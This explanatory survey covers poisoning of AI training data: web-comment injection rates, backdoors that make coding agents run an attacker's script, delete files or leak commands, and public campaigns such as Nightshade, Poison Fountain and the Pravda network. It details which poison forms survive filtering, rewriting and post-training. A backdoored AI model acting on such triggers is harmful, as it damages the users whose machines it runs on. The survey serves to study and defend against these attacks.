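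*AI Data Security* (2025), a guide by the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, recommends both remedies: checksums for lists of links, and random or delayed snapshots for sites like Wikipedia. The agencies still described Wikipedia's snapshots as happening at known times, which suggests that the schedule had not changed, but they took their figures from the 2023 research and may not have checked again.

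Neither remedy protects text crawled from the open web. A checksum needs a trustworthy original to compare against, and the NSA and its partners point out that a crawled page has none. Most training text comes from crawls. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, an open training set for language models, compared with 0.067% from Wikipedia.

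### From a comment to a training document

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, published in July 2026, deals with this larger source. The attacker in this study owns no websites and leaves comments on other people's. The researchers call their method HalfLife. It estimates the chance that a planted comment ends up in a training set:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered).

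The three terms are the chance that a crawled page accepts comments, the chance that the comment survives when the page is converted to plain text, and the chance that the page then passes the developer's filters. Each term applies only to pages that passed the previous step.

The researchers took pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl archive, replaced the existing comments with their own question-and-answer pairs, which averaged 37.5 words, and ran the results through the extraction and filtering steps of Dolma 3. They posted nothing on real websites, but they did set up a private WordPress site and confirmed that comments posted there appeared in the text a crawler would store.

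| Stage | What happens | Share that gets through | Pages left out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a page | The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Text extraction | Software removes menus, code and other clutter | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Rule-based filters | Rules reject blocked sites, very short or repetitive pages, and pages full of symbols | 28.8% | 704 |
| Language filter | A classifier and a word check keep only English | 40.4% | 284 |
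| Quality filter | A classifier scores the page against a threshold for its topic | 47.1% | 134 |

The three filters together let through

0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 = 5.5%,

and the whole chain gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.13%.

Removing duplicate documents, another usual step in data curation, made no difference to the result.

The researchers note that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more text than all of Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3. To reach that share, an attacker would have to comment on every page that takes comments, which no one is likely to do.

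Advertisements, another possible way to put text on other people's pages, failed at the extraction stage. Common Crawl stores a page before its scripts run, when advertising slots are usually empty. The researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million slots on 330,567 pages. They then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser so that the slots could fill. Most of the advertisements appeared in frames that the browser isolates from the surrounding page, and the little text outside those frames was automatic filler or stray code rather than text from advertisers.

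### How many attempts 250 documents would take

If 0.13% of attempts succeed, getting 250 poisoned documents into the training set takes

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 attempts.

Most of these attempts would fail immediately because the page has no comment section. The attacker would post only about 6,400 comments, which is a small number for a spam program.

The 3.4% figure is too high, however, because it counts every page where the researchers detected a comment system, whether or not a stranger could use it. In their breakdown by platform, only about 23% of pages with comments accepted them without an account. If the attack works as often on those pages as on the rest, an attacker without accounts would have to try more than 800,000 pages. The simulation also left out spam filters and moderators, and it used pages that were already in the archive, whereas a real attacker needs the crawler to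 return after the comment appears.

The language filter removes about 60% of the pages that reach it, but an attacker who comments only on English pages can avoid most of that loss. The comment itself has little effect on whether a page passes the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, and pages with planted ones passed 5.5% of the time. The difference is probably small because the software scores the whole page, and the comment is only a few dozen words of it. For the same reason, an attacker gains little by polishing the wording. When the researchers had a language model revise comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, the survival rate did not improve significantly.

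The estimate depends heavily on the developer's filters. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, ran a sample of unfiltered Common Crawl pages through reconstructions of three well-known sets of filters. C4 kept 15.3% of the pages, FineWeb kept 8.7%, and DCLM kept 0.2%. If pages with planted comments survived at those rates, getting 250 of them through would take between about 50,000 and nearly 4 million attempts.

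### Poison found in real crawls

Zhang and colleagues also looked for deliberately bad text that had already reached the archives. Some website owners run programs that feed crawlers endless pages of generated nonsense, and others serve text and code containing deliberate errors. The researchers checked eight addresses that Reddit users had identified as sources of such material. Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three of the addresses between January and June 2026.

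They then searched FineWeb, which is a released training set as well as a set of filters. Its data end in mid-2025, so only one of the three sites could have contributed to it. The two monthly crawls they searched held 36 nonsense pages from that site, and one of them was in FineWeb. When the researchers ran the site's archived pages through their reconstruction of the filters, 3.0% passed, which predicts about one page out of 36. A single page is weak evidence, and the site's owner controlled the whole page, not just a comment, but it is a real case of junk text passing from a website into a training set.

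The filters check the form of a text but not whether it is true. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the layout of one nonsense site and filled it with random text, and 91.9% of the pages passed FineWeb's filters. When they removed the full stops at the ends of paragraphs, only 16.4% passed. They also tested code from a service that deliberately generates faulty examples. Two-thirds of the samples they checked by hand contained errors such as broken logic, but the filters for StarCoder2, a model for writing code, kept 93.6% of the service's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub.

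### Which poison survives rewriting

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before they train on it. The HalfLife researchers tested how this affects different kinds of poison. They planted each kind in at least 250 documents that had passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

After rewriting, only 1.2% of the documents poisoned with gibberish still had both the trigger and the garbled answer. Claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents. When a harmful answer was attached to a trigger, the answer survived in 70.0% of documents, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%. An instruction to write good prose leads a model to remove meaningless strings as noise, but gives it no reason to remove fluent opinions.

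The figure of 250 documents therefore doesn't directly apply to web comments. Souly and colleagues measured it for gibberish after a trigger, a kind of poison that rewriting removes. If a developer trained only on rewritten text, about three of 250 such documents would remain poisoned, and an attacker would need more than 15 million attempts to end up with 250.

Planted opinions survive rewriting, but the 250-document experiment didn't test them. They also compete with more clean text than a trigger does, because clean text already contains plenty about well-known companies. The documents in that experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, so matching the total amount of poisoned text would take about 8,400 surviving comments. Nobody has shown whether the number of documents or the amount of text matters more here.

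### What planted opinions did to models

To measure the effect of opinions that do get through, the researchers trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text from Dolma 3. They mixed in short exchanges that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. These exchanges made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of all tokens. They then gave each model pairs of new statements that were identical except for the swapped names, and recorded how often the model assigned a higher probability to the version favouring the attacker's choice.

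Clean models showed almost no preference, favoring that version 52–55% of the time. The table gives the increase over this level in percentage points, before and after instruction tuning (fine-tuning on sample requests and good answers). The tuning data contained no poison.

| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% poison | Before tuning, 0.1% poison | After tuning, 0.1% poison | Share of the 0.1% effect that remained |
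|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Before tuning, the highest poison rate affected every model about equally, while the lowest rate affected larger models more. The larger models were also trained on more text, so the same rate gave the largest model 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest. The stronger effect on larger models may therefore reflect the amount of poison as well as model size.

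Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, especially in larger models, whereas some backdoors planted in coding agents grow stronger with model size. In the largest model, 14% of the shift remained at the highest poison rate and about a fifth at the lowest. The remaining shifts were only two or three points, and some of that may be chance, since each pair of rivals had only 20 test pairs.

The poison's layout also mattered. The figures in the table come from exchanges labelled as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. The same kind of text without labels looked more like a real comment and shifted the untuned models nearly as much, but after tuning it had almost no effect on the two largest models (0.1 and −0.3 points).

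Even the lowest poison rate would be hard to reach with comments. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, and 0.001% of that is 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try nearly 8 million pages to get that many comments included. Tuning then mostly removed the planted opinion, though the models were very small and the researchers used only one tuning recipe. They also suggest that an attacker might do better in a language with less text on the web, where the same number of comments makes up a larger share.

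### Keeping comments out

The simplest defence against this attack is to treat comments separately from the rest of the page. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* proposes that developers remove comments before extracting the text, or give them their own filters. Removing them would also discard a lot of genuine discussion, some of it useful for training. Developers could instead give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or compare successive crawls of a page and flag new comments.

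Website owners can make the first step harder by requiring accounts, limiting how fast a visitor can post and removing repetitive comments. They already have reasons to, since readers dislike spam. The researchers did not test these measures, but WordPress runs on about 85% of the pages where they found comments, so stricter WordPress defaults could stop strangers from commenting on many pages.

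## Backdoors planted in coding agents through their training data

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read files, edit them and run commands on a computer. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published in October 2026, describes backdoors in coding agents that survived all the later training and worked more often in bigger models. In contrast, instruction tuning removed most of the preferences that planted exchanges had given to language models, and it removed a larger share from the bigger models.

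### Why a backdoor matters more in an agent

A backdoored chatbot can only produce text, which may be false or dangerous but does no damage until somebody acts on it. An agent's output includes commands, which the software around the model runs, often with all the user's permissions. A backdoored agent can therefore delete files, send them to a stranger or install a program before anyone has read its output.

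Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, describe an agent's work as a loop. The surrounding software, called a harness, gives the model a context c_k, which contains its instructions, a list of tools and everything that has happened so far. The model f responds with an action a_k = f(c_k), such as a request to run a command. The harness carries out the action, gets a result o_k and adds both to the context:

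c_{k+1} = c_k + (a_k, o_k).

The loop repeats until the model writes a final message. Meanwhile, the context fills with material that the user didn't write and may never see, such as file contents, web pages and error messages. A trigger anywhere in that material can set off the backdoor.

A backdoor attack resembles prompt injection, but the trigger doesn't need to contain an instruction, because the model learned what to do during training. A filter that searches incoming text for suspicious instructions would probably miss such a trigger.

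### Earlier tests of safety training

An outsider's backdoor is useful only if it survives later training. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety training removes an existing backdoor. They fine-tuned models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and code with security holes when it gave the next year. They then applied ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model against it. The backdoor survived all three and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to find.

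Hubinger and colleagues controlled the fine-tuning and were trying to make a lasting backdoor, so their result doesn't show what an outsider could achieve. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, came closer to an outsider's position by poisoning only the pretraining text. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then turned them into chatbots using clean examples and preference data. They tried to make the models produce gibberish, reveal their prompts, express a planted belief or obey harmful requests. All but the last attack measurably affected the finished chatbots, and the gibberish attack still worked at a poison rate of 0.001%.

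One likely reason for the exception is that safety training directly discourages models from obeying harmful requests but not from producing gibberish. It may be equally weak against a backdoor that runs a particular command, but neither study tested agents that ran commands.

### Poisoning only the pretraining text

The attacker in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* can only add documents to the pretraining text. They don't know the model's architecture, how the developer will post-train it or what format its conversations will use. They aim to make the finished agent run a command that downloads a script from their server and executes it. The command is fixed, but the attacker can rewrite the script at any time, even years after the model learned the command.

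The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the architecture of Qwen3, a family of open models. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens of web text from FineWeb. In the main runs, the poison made up 0.1% of this text, or about 500,000 short documents.

They then trained each model to act as a command-line agent, using only clean data. They trained it on about 144,000 example answers, nearly half of them about terminal commands and coding, and on 9,369 pairs of better and worse answers to safety-related requests. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train it on 200 command-line tasks that a program could check.

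The study used two kinds of trigger. A rare-string trigger is a sequence of characters that almost never occurs in normal text, so the attacker has to put it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. An ordinary-text trigger occurs naturally in the victim's work. In this study, it was any file path containing a particular company's name, which would let an attacker target that company without access to its computers. The experiment used only invented paths.

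For each trigger, the researchers wrote about 1,000 test requests and sampled 32 answers to each. The table shows how often the finished agents produced the attacker's command with the more effective kind of poison. "32 tries" is the share of requests for which at least one of the 32 answers contained the command, and "Single try" is the share of all answers that contained it.

| Parameters | Ordinary text, 32 tries | Ordinary text, single try | Rare string, 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
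|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The researchers prefer the 32-try figure because a deployed agent encounters the same trigger many times, across many users, and the attacker may need only one success. The other figure is a better guide to the risk for one user making one request, which is about one in two for the ordinary-text trigger and one in 55 for the rare string.

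The rare string also worked on only a small part of the requests. If every request had been equally vulnerable, a 1.8% chance per try would have produced the command at least once in 32 tries for

1 − (1 − 0.018)^32 ≈ 44%

of them. The measured figure was 10.5%, so the successes were concentrated in a minority of requests, and the other nine-tenths never produced the command at all.

Each figure in the table is an average over three training runs that differed only in their random seed, and their results varied widely. For the ordinary-text trigger in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the 32-try figure ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The largest model's results varied less, from 87.9% to 96.7%.

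The researchers counted an attack as successful if the command appeared in the agent's answer, but they did not let the agents run it. They had another language model assess a sample of the answers. In its judgment, the command would have downloaded and run the script in 98.5% of the sampled answers for the ordinary-text trigger and 93.7% of those for the rare string.

### Was the trigger really responsible?

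Clean models never produced the command in response to any of the triggered requests. The poisoned agents never produced it in response to 300 ordinary command-line requests without a trigger. When the researchers removed the trigger from the rare-string test requests, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of answers. The poisoned models were as capable as the clean ones. At the largest size, they averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model, so an ordinary test of ability would not have revealed the backdoor.

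With the ordinary-text trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model learned to respond to the company's name in any path, not just in memorised ones. After the first stage of post-training, it produced the command for 92.0% of requests with new paths and 92.2% of requests with paths from the poisoned documents.

However, the test requests differed along with the triggers, so the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% can't be attributed to the triggers alone. The ordinary paths appeared in requests to set up a machine, where downloading and running a script can be natural, and at least one such request explicitly asked for a remote setup script. The rare string appeared in unrelated jobs, such as checking which files had changed recently, and the researchers had removed any request to download or install something. They also don't report testing the same setup requests with another company's paths, which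 would show how much of the 92.7% depended on the path and how much on the kind of job.

### Why post-training did not remove it

With the ordinary-text trigger, the largest model's 32-try success rate averaged 30.2% after pretraining. It rose to 92.0% after training on example answers and stayed near that level after preference training (91.3%) and reinforcement learning (92.7%). Clean post-training therefore made the backdoor more effective instead of removing it. The tests used the agent's conversation format, which a model has not learned after pretraining alone. Once the examples had taught it that format and how to use a terminal, it could act on what it had learned from the poisoned documents.

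The results depended heavily on the form of those documents. Some demonstrated the behaviour in made-up conversations where a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant answered with the command. Others stated a rule in ordinary prose, such as a forum answer or a note about a software change. In the 4-billion-parameter model, documents that stated the rule produced the 92.7% and 10.5% in the table, while demonstrations produced 3.2% and 0.0%.

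The researchers suggest that a demonstration teaches a way of replying, which clean conversations can overwrite by teaching the model to reply differently in similar situations. In their view, a stated rule teaches something more like a fact about how certain computers work. Post-training teaches the agent how to use a terminal but doesn't cover that supposed fact, so it goes uncorrected. When the agent later meets the trigger, it can use the supposed fact to choose a command, even in a format absent from the poisoned documents. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) had earlier found that fine-tuning a model on invented documents can make it believe the claims in them.

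This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The demonstrations had almost no effect at any stage, including just after pretraining, so the results don't show that a habit formed and then disappeared. The made-up conversations used 32 public formats, none of which matched the agent's own, and that mismatch alone might explain why the conversations had so little effect.

The stronger kind of poison is also harder to filter. A filter can search web text for the markers of a chat transcript, but a rule stated in prose has no such markers, and an ordinary file path doesn't stand out in a technical document. Rewriting the text might not help much either, since it removes most odd triggers but leaves most fluent opinions in place. A false rule about file paths looks more like an opinion than like noise, although nobody has tested whether it would survive rewriting.

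### How much poison the attack needed

To supply 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, an attacker would need 100 million tokens, far more than most outsiders could manage. That would be two million web comments of about 50 tokens each. At the 0.13% inclusion rate estimated for Dolma 3, getting that many comments included would take about 1.5 billion attempts.

The researchers therefore tried smaller amounts of poison, using the rare string and the 4-billion-parameter model, with one training run at each amount. The 32-try success rate was 20.0% at 0.1% poison, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. The smallest amount was 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens. With that amount, the command appeared for about 14 of the 1,000 requests, and in 0.07% of all answers. It never appeared for the same requests without the trigger, so the backdoor was real but very weak. The rise from 0.8% to 1.4% as the poison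 decreased is probably chance.

The attack failed in further runs below 0.0005%. With 250 poisoned documents, the models never produced the command in any of the five combinations of size and trigger tested, which covered all three model sizes. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough for a gibberish backdoor at every model size they tested, but their documents were about eight times as long. The 2,500 documents in the agent study contained roughly as much text as those 250, and still produced only the 1.4%. A backdoor that produces a specific command and has to survive post-training evidently needs much more poisoned text than one that produces gibberish in a model that has had no post-training.

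The smaller runs also weaken the claim that bigger models are always more vulnerable. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the 32-try success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. These results show that one run at one size is weak evidence, but they don't disprove the trend, because each comes from a single run and the models trained on different amounts of text. The steady increase with size comes from the runs at 0.1%, which used three seeds for each model.

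### From a small agent to a commercial one

Four billion parameters is small for a coding agent. The researchers expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, which is a reasonable guess, but it extends a trend across three small models to systems that are orders of magnitude larger. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* compared several other attacks under the same conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with size. One backdoor meant to carry over from one language to another had near-perfect reported results in larger models but failed completely in models of 1 to 4 billion parameters.

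The post-training was also much simpler than a commercial developer's. Reinforcement learning used only 200 tasks, each answered in a single turn. Real agents work through long tasks, and training on those might weaken the backdoor or, like the single-turn training, leave it in place. Many developers also train on selected, high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and nobody knows how that stage would affect a backdoor.

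The attack also planted only one fixed command. A more flexible backdoor might make the agent add a security hole suited to the code it is working on. The study doesn't show that poisoned pretraining text could teach this behaviour, or that it would last as long as the fixed command did.

### Poisoning a dataset or model that developers share

An attacker who can reach post-training needs far less text, but has to persuade somebody to use it. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes how an attacker can contribute poisoned examples to an open dataset that developers trust. Another approach is to publish a complete model that already has the backdoor. *Trained to betray*, by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, published on Microsoft's security blog in November 2026, explains how poisoned datasets and poisoned models can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's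 code.

*Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes an attack that altered only 200 of 20,000 programming examples (1%) in a public collection that developers use to teach models to reason. A model trained on the altered collection imported the wrong software package in 98% of its web-scraping programs. An attacker could publish a malicious package under that name and wait for people to install it.

The 200 altered examples covered a wide range of programming tasks but not web scraping, so an inspector who checked only the web-scraping examples would have found nothing wrong. This attack is closer to targeted poisoning than to a backdoor, since it needs no trigger. The behavior is also easy for a model to learn, because import lines look much the same in every program.

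Syros and colleagues tested the other route, in which the attacker controls all of the fine-tuning and then publishes the model. They used Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, which are small enough to run on a personal computer. The clean training data were records of about 2,400 programming tasks that a larger model had solved correctly. In the poisoned records, the trigger appeared in a tool's output, and the agent responded with a harmful action. Depending on the version, the action deleted the project's files, leaked every command the user ran, or opened the computer to remote control.

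For each poisoned record, the researchers added a matching clean one without the trigger, so that the model would learn to respond to the trigger and not to its surroundings. They expressed the poison rate ρ as a share of the original clean data. With one matching record for each poisoned one, the share of poison in the final mixture is

ρ / (1 + 2ρ),

so a stated rate of 50% means that 25% of the training records contained poison. That is still an enormous share compared with the pretraining attack.

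At this rate, the backdoor worked in 84.1% to 94.8% of tests on software projects that were not in the training data. At a stated rate of 25%, it worked in 32.7% to 63.4% of them. At 10% or below, the researchers tested only the version that leaked commands. It sometimes worked on tasks like those in the training data, but never on unfamiliar projects. A developer who tests for backdoors on familiar tasks could therefore overestimate how well an attack would work elsewhere.

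If the poisoning rate were a percentage of the 2,400 clean records, 10% would mean only about 240 poisoned records, and 50% about 1,200. Pallakonda and colleagues also found that learning a hidden malicious action took hundreds of examples. Syros and colleagues kept the amount of clean data constant, so their results can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned records from that of their share.

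The backdoor also depended on the reasoning the model writes before it acts. In the poisoned records, this reasoning acknowledged the trigger and the harmful action. When the researchers left those acknowledgements out, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger one. Someone who read the agent's reasoning might therefore notice the attack, but a user who read only the final message might miss it, because that message could describe just the job they had asked for.

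### A backdoor that survives repairs

Planting the backdoor made both models worse at ordinary programming, which might have discouraged people from using them, but the attacker could repair much of the damage with a short period of clean reinforcement learning. The smaller model's average score on TerminalBench-Lite, a set of command-line tasks, fell from 31.0% to 24.1% after poisoning and rose to 35.6% after 12 steps of this training. Its attack success rate hardly changed, going from 94.8% to 96.2%.

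The repair was less complete for the larger model. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, its score fell from 54.3% to 47.4% and was still 47.3% after 22 steps. Much of the loss came from tasks where the model ran out of time. When the researchers excluded those tasks, the repaired model scored 57.9%, close to the clean model's 59.2%. The repaired model's attack success rate stayed at about 84%.

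Both this study and the pretraining one found that reinforcement learning on clean tasks left the backdoor almost intact, which makes sense if the trigger never appears in those tasks. But both studies used short training runs, so a much longer run might still slowly wear the backdoor away, as clean pretraining did in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

The attacker doesn't have to know which harness the victim will use. Syros and colleagues trained their backdoor on records from Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, where it worked in 97.0% of tests with the smaller model and 91.0% with the larger. With no changes to the models, it also worked in 74.0% and 77.0% of tests in Pi, an open-source harness, and in 37.3% and 63.0% in OpenAI's Codex. Harnesses increasingly describe their tools to the model in a standard way, which makes it easier to swap models but also helps a backdoor trained on one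 harness work in others.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

All of these backdoors were experiments. Real attackers have used simpler methods to reach users of coding tools, such as the fake extension analysed in Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). "Backdoor" in that title has the older meaning of a hidden way into a computer, and the attack did not involve training data. Attackers have little reason to poison a model as long as people will install malicious software directly.

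Attackers can also tamper with a finished model without poisoning any data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes turning a capable agent into a backdoored one by editing fewer than ten of its neurons. Kobie (2026) reported in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft had not seen anyone use this technique in a real attack. Checking the training data would not reveal such a change.

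Malware scanners are useful for finding malicious code hidden in a downloaded model's files, but they don't address poisoning of the model itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes poisoning from this hidden code, which can run as soon as somebody loads the model. A poisoned model's files may contain only numbers, and people can't read its behaviour from those numbers as they can from a program's source code.

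Since developers can't guarantee clean data, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* recommends controlling what the agent is allowed to do. An operator can run the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, and give it only the permissions it needs. The harness can also refuse commands that are not on an approved list, or require a person to confirm risky ones. The operator doesn't need to know the trigger, because the attack still has to go through a command that the harness can block. These measures would help less against the wrong package in *Thought-Transfer*, since a developer might accept the agent's code and later install the package outside the sandbox.

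## Public campaigns to spoil or steer AI training data

The backdoors in coding agents existed only in experiments, but many people outside laboratories are openly trying to change what AI models learn. Artists alter their pictures, website owners serve faulty code to crawlers, and a network of pro-Russian websites publishes articles in bulk. Chatbots have repeated some of these campaigns' false claims, but there is much less evidence that any campaign has changed a model through its training.

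### Nightshade

Image generators learn from pictures with captions. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the University of Chicago, introduced a program that alters a picture so that a generator trained on it connects the caption with the wrong thing.

Suppose an artist has a picture of a dog. Nightshade takes a picture of something else, such as a cat, and adjusts the dog's pixels until a feature extractor, the part of a generator that turns a picture into a list of numbers, gives nearly the same numbers for both. It searches for the change δ that minimises

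D(F(x + δ), F(x_cat)),

where x is the artist's picture, F(x) is its list of features, and D is the distance between two such lists. A limit on how visible δ may be keeps the picture looking like a dog to people. The caption still reads "dog", so training on the picture moves the generator's concept of a dog towards a cat.

The attack needs few images because poisoned images compete only with clean images of the same concept. Shan and colleagues found that, in a large training set, more than 92% of concepts each appeared with less than 0.04% of the images. When they continued training Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator, fewer than 100 poisoned images were enough to corrupt a concept. In one demonstration, requests for a dog produced distorted animals after 50 poisoned images and cats after 300. The damage spread to related words such as "puppy", and attacking a few hundred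 concepts at once ruined the model's images more generally.

The group released the program in January 2024, and VentureBeat reported 250,000 downloads within five days. Shan and colleagues had found several ways of filtering out the altered images to be of limited use. In *LightShed* (2025), however, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues used the public program to make pairs of clean and altered images, then trained a network to reconstruct the alteration. The network detected Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy, and subtracting the reconstructed alteration removed most of its effect.

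Artists who alter their pictures to disrupt AI training are at a disadvantage because they can't update a picture after somebody has copied it, while a developer can wait for a better tool to remove the alteration. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues made the same argument about altered photographs of faces in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021). But if a developer detects an altered picture and discards it, that may be all the artist wanted. The artist loses if the developer removes the alteration and trains on the picture anyway.

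Nobody has publicly shown that Nightshade corrupted a commercial image generator. The experiments tested the effect of training on a known number of altered images, but outsiders don't know how many such images any commercial model was trained on, or what the developer did to them before training.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain is a campaign that began in January 2026. Its organisers consider machine intelligence a threat to the human species and state on their website that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes how website owners hide links in their pages that lead crawlers to a practically endless supply of code containing logic errors and other bugs. An anonymous member told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the people behind the project worked for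 major American AI companies.

Some website owners object more narrowly to crawlers that ignore their instructions and overload small sites. A site gives these instructions in a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages crawlers should not visit. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plugin for a popular type of web forum, adds hidden links to poisoned pages but by default also uses robots.txt to tell crawlers not to visit them. A crawler that obeys the file never receives the poison, which makes the protest more selective but also means the poison should not reach training sets built from crawls that follow robots.txt.

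The size of the Poison Fountain campaign is hard to estimate. AI Minor News Flash's *Feed the AI Some Poison!* (2026) reports that the Reddit community r/PoisonFountain wants to supply crawlers with one terabyte of poison a day by the end of 2026. That is a target for how much text to serve, and it gives little indication of how much developers will train on. Deliberately faulty code can pass developers' filters, but no published before-and-after measurements show that Poison Fountain has made a deployed model worse at programming.

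### The president who did not die of rabies

Another Reddit community, r/poisonai, spreads absurd false claims instead of faulty code. It started in January 2026 and had about 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). In June, members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies after Vice President JD Vance bit him. DuckDuckGo's AI search feature then displayed the false claim that Trump had died of rabies on 7 June.

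DuckDuckGo's AI appears to have taken its false answer about Trump's death from pages it looked up while answering, although OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), a partly AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, attributes the answer to poisoned training. According to a report collected by the AI Incident Database, the answer cited two websites as its sources. The OECD entry is dated 25 June, less than three weeks after the supposed death, which would be very little time to collect new text, train a model on it and release it. The false answer also disappeared soon afterwards, which fits a search result better than something the model had learned.

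The claim had also spread beyond Reddit. The Tom's Guide article *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* describes a report on a site called WKNA49 News that presented the death as real. A search tool that compared several pages could therefore have found apparent confirmation, even though they all repeated the same joke.

In an even faster case, quoted in Schneier's blog post *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a journalist spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini app and other leading chatbots were repeating the ranking. Despite the post's title, a change that fast almost certainly came from web search rather than training. Few other pages would have mentioned the subject, so the invented ranking had little competition.

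To show that a false claim had entered a model's parameters, a tester would have to turn off web search and ask the question again. Comparing the model with a version trained before the claim appeared would also help. Neither the rabies reports nor the hot-dog story describes such a test.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a collection of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) put its size at 150 sites, about 40 of them in Russian. The Decoder noted that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. This small audience is one reason to suspect that the publishers were writing for crawlers and search engines. Researchers call this "LLM grooming", a term that covers both poisoning training data and filling the search results that a chatbot reads.

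NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, put 15 false stories from the network to ten chatbots and reported in March 2025 that they repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They ran four instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave

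4 × 4 × 2 × 13 = 416 answers.

Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim. The chatbots cited the network's websites in 34 answers (8%), but just four of those used the citation to support a false claim. Most of the others treated the claim with some caution, but about a third presented the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one answer explicitly identified it as a source of disinformation.

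The choice of questions explains part of the gap between 5% and 33%. Alyukov and colleagues took five questions from NewsGuard, wrote five about similarly obscure claims and added three about well-known falsehoods that the press had already debunked. All 34 citations came in response to the ten obscure questions, so the rate for those was

34 / 320 = 10.6%.

Nearly all of them came from Copilot, so its rate on obscure questions must have been much higher. Alyukov and colleagues also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for counting some answers that identified a claim as disinformation. UTS (2025), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, describes an informal retest in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's false stories and linked to fact-checks.

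Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, subjects that reliable sources have hardly covered. If a question closely matches a story that appears only on Pravda sites, a search may return little else. They argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across many kinds of question, not just obscure ones.

That argument is only partly convincing, because a propagandist can look for a data void and fill it. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes data voids as places where hostile states may be trying to influence chatbots, and Lawfare describes how a false story can saturate fringe websites until chatbots repeat it. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone can create a data void deliberately. But their results show that most people would rarely see the network's claims, since they would have to ask about an obscure subject in a way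 that matched its stories.

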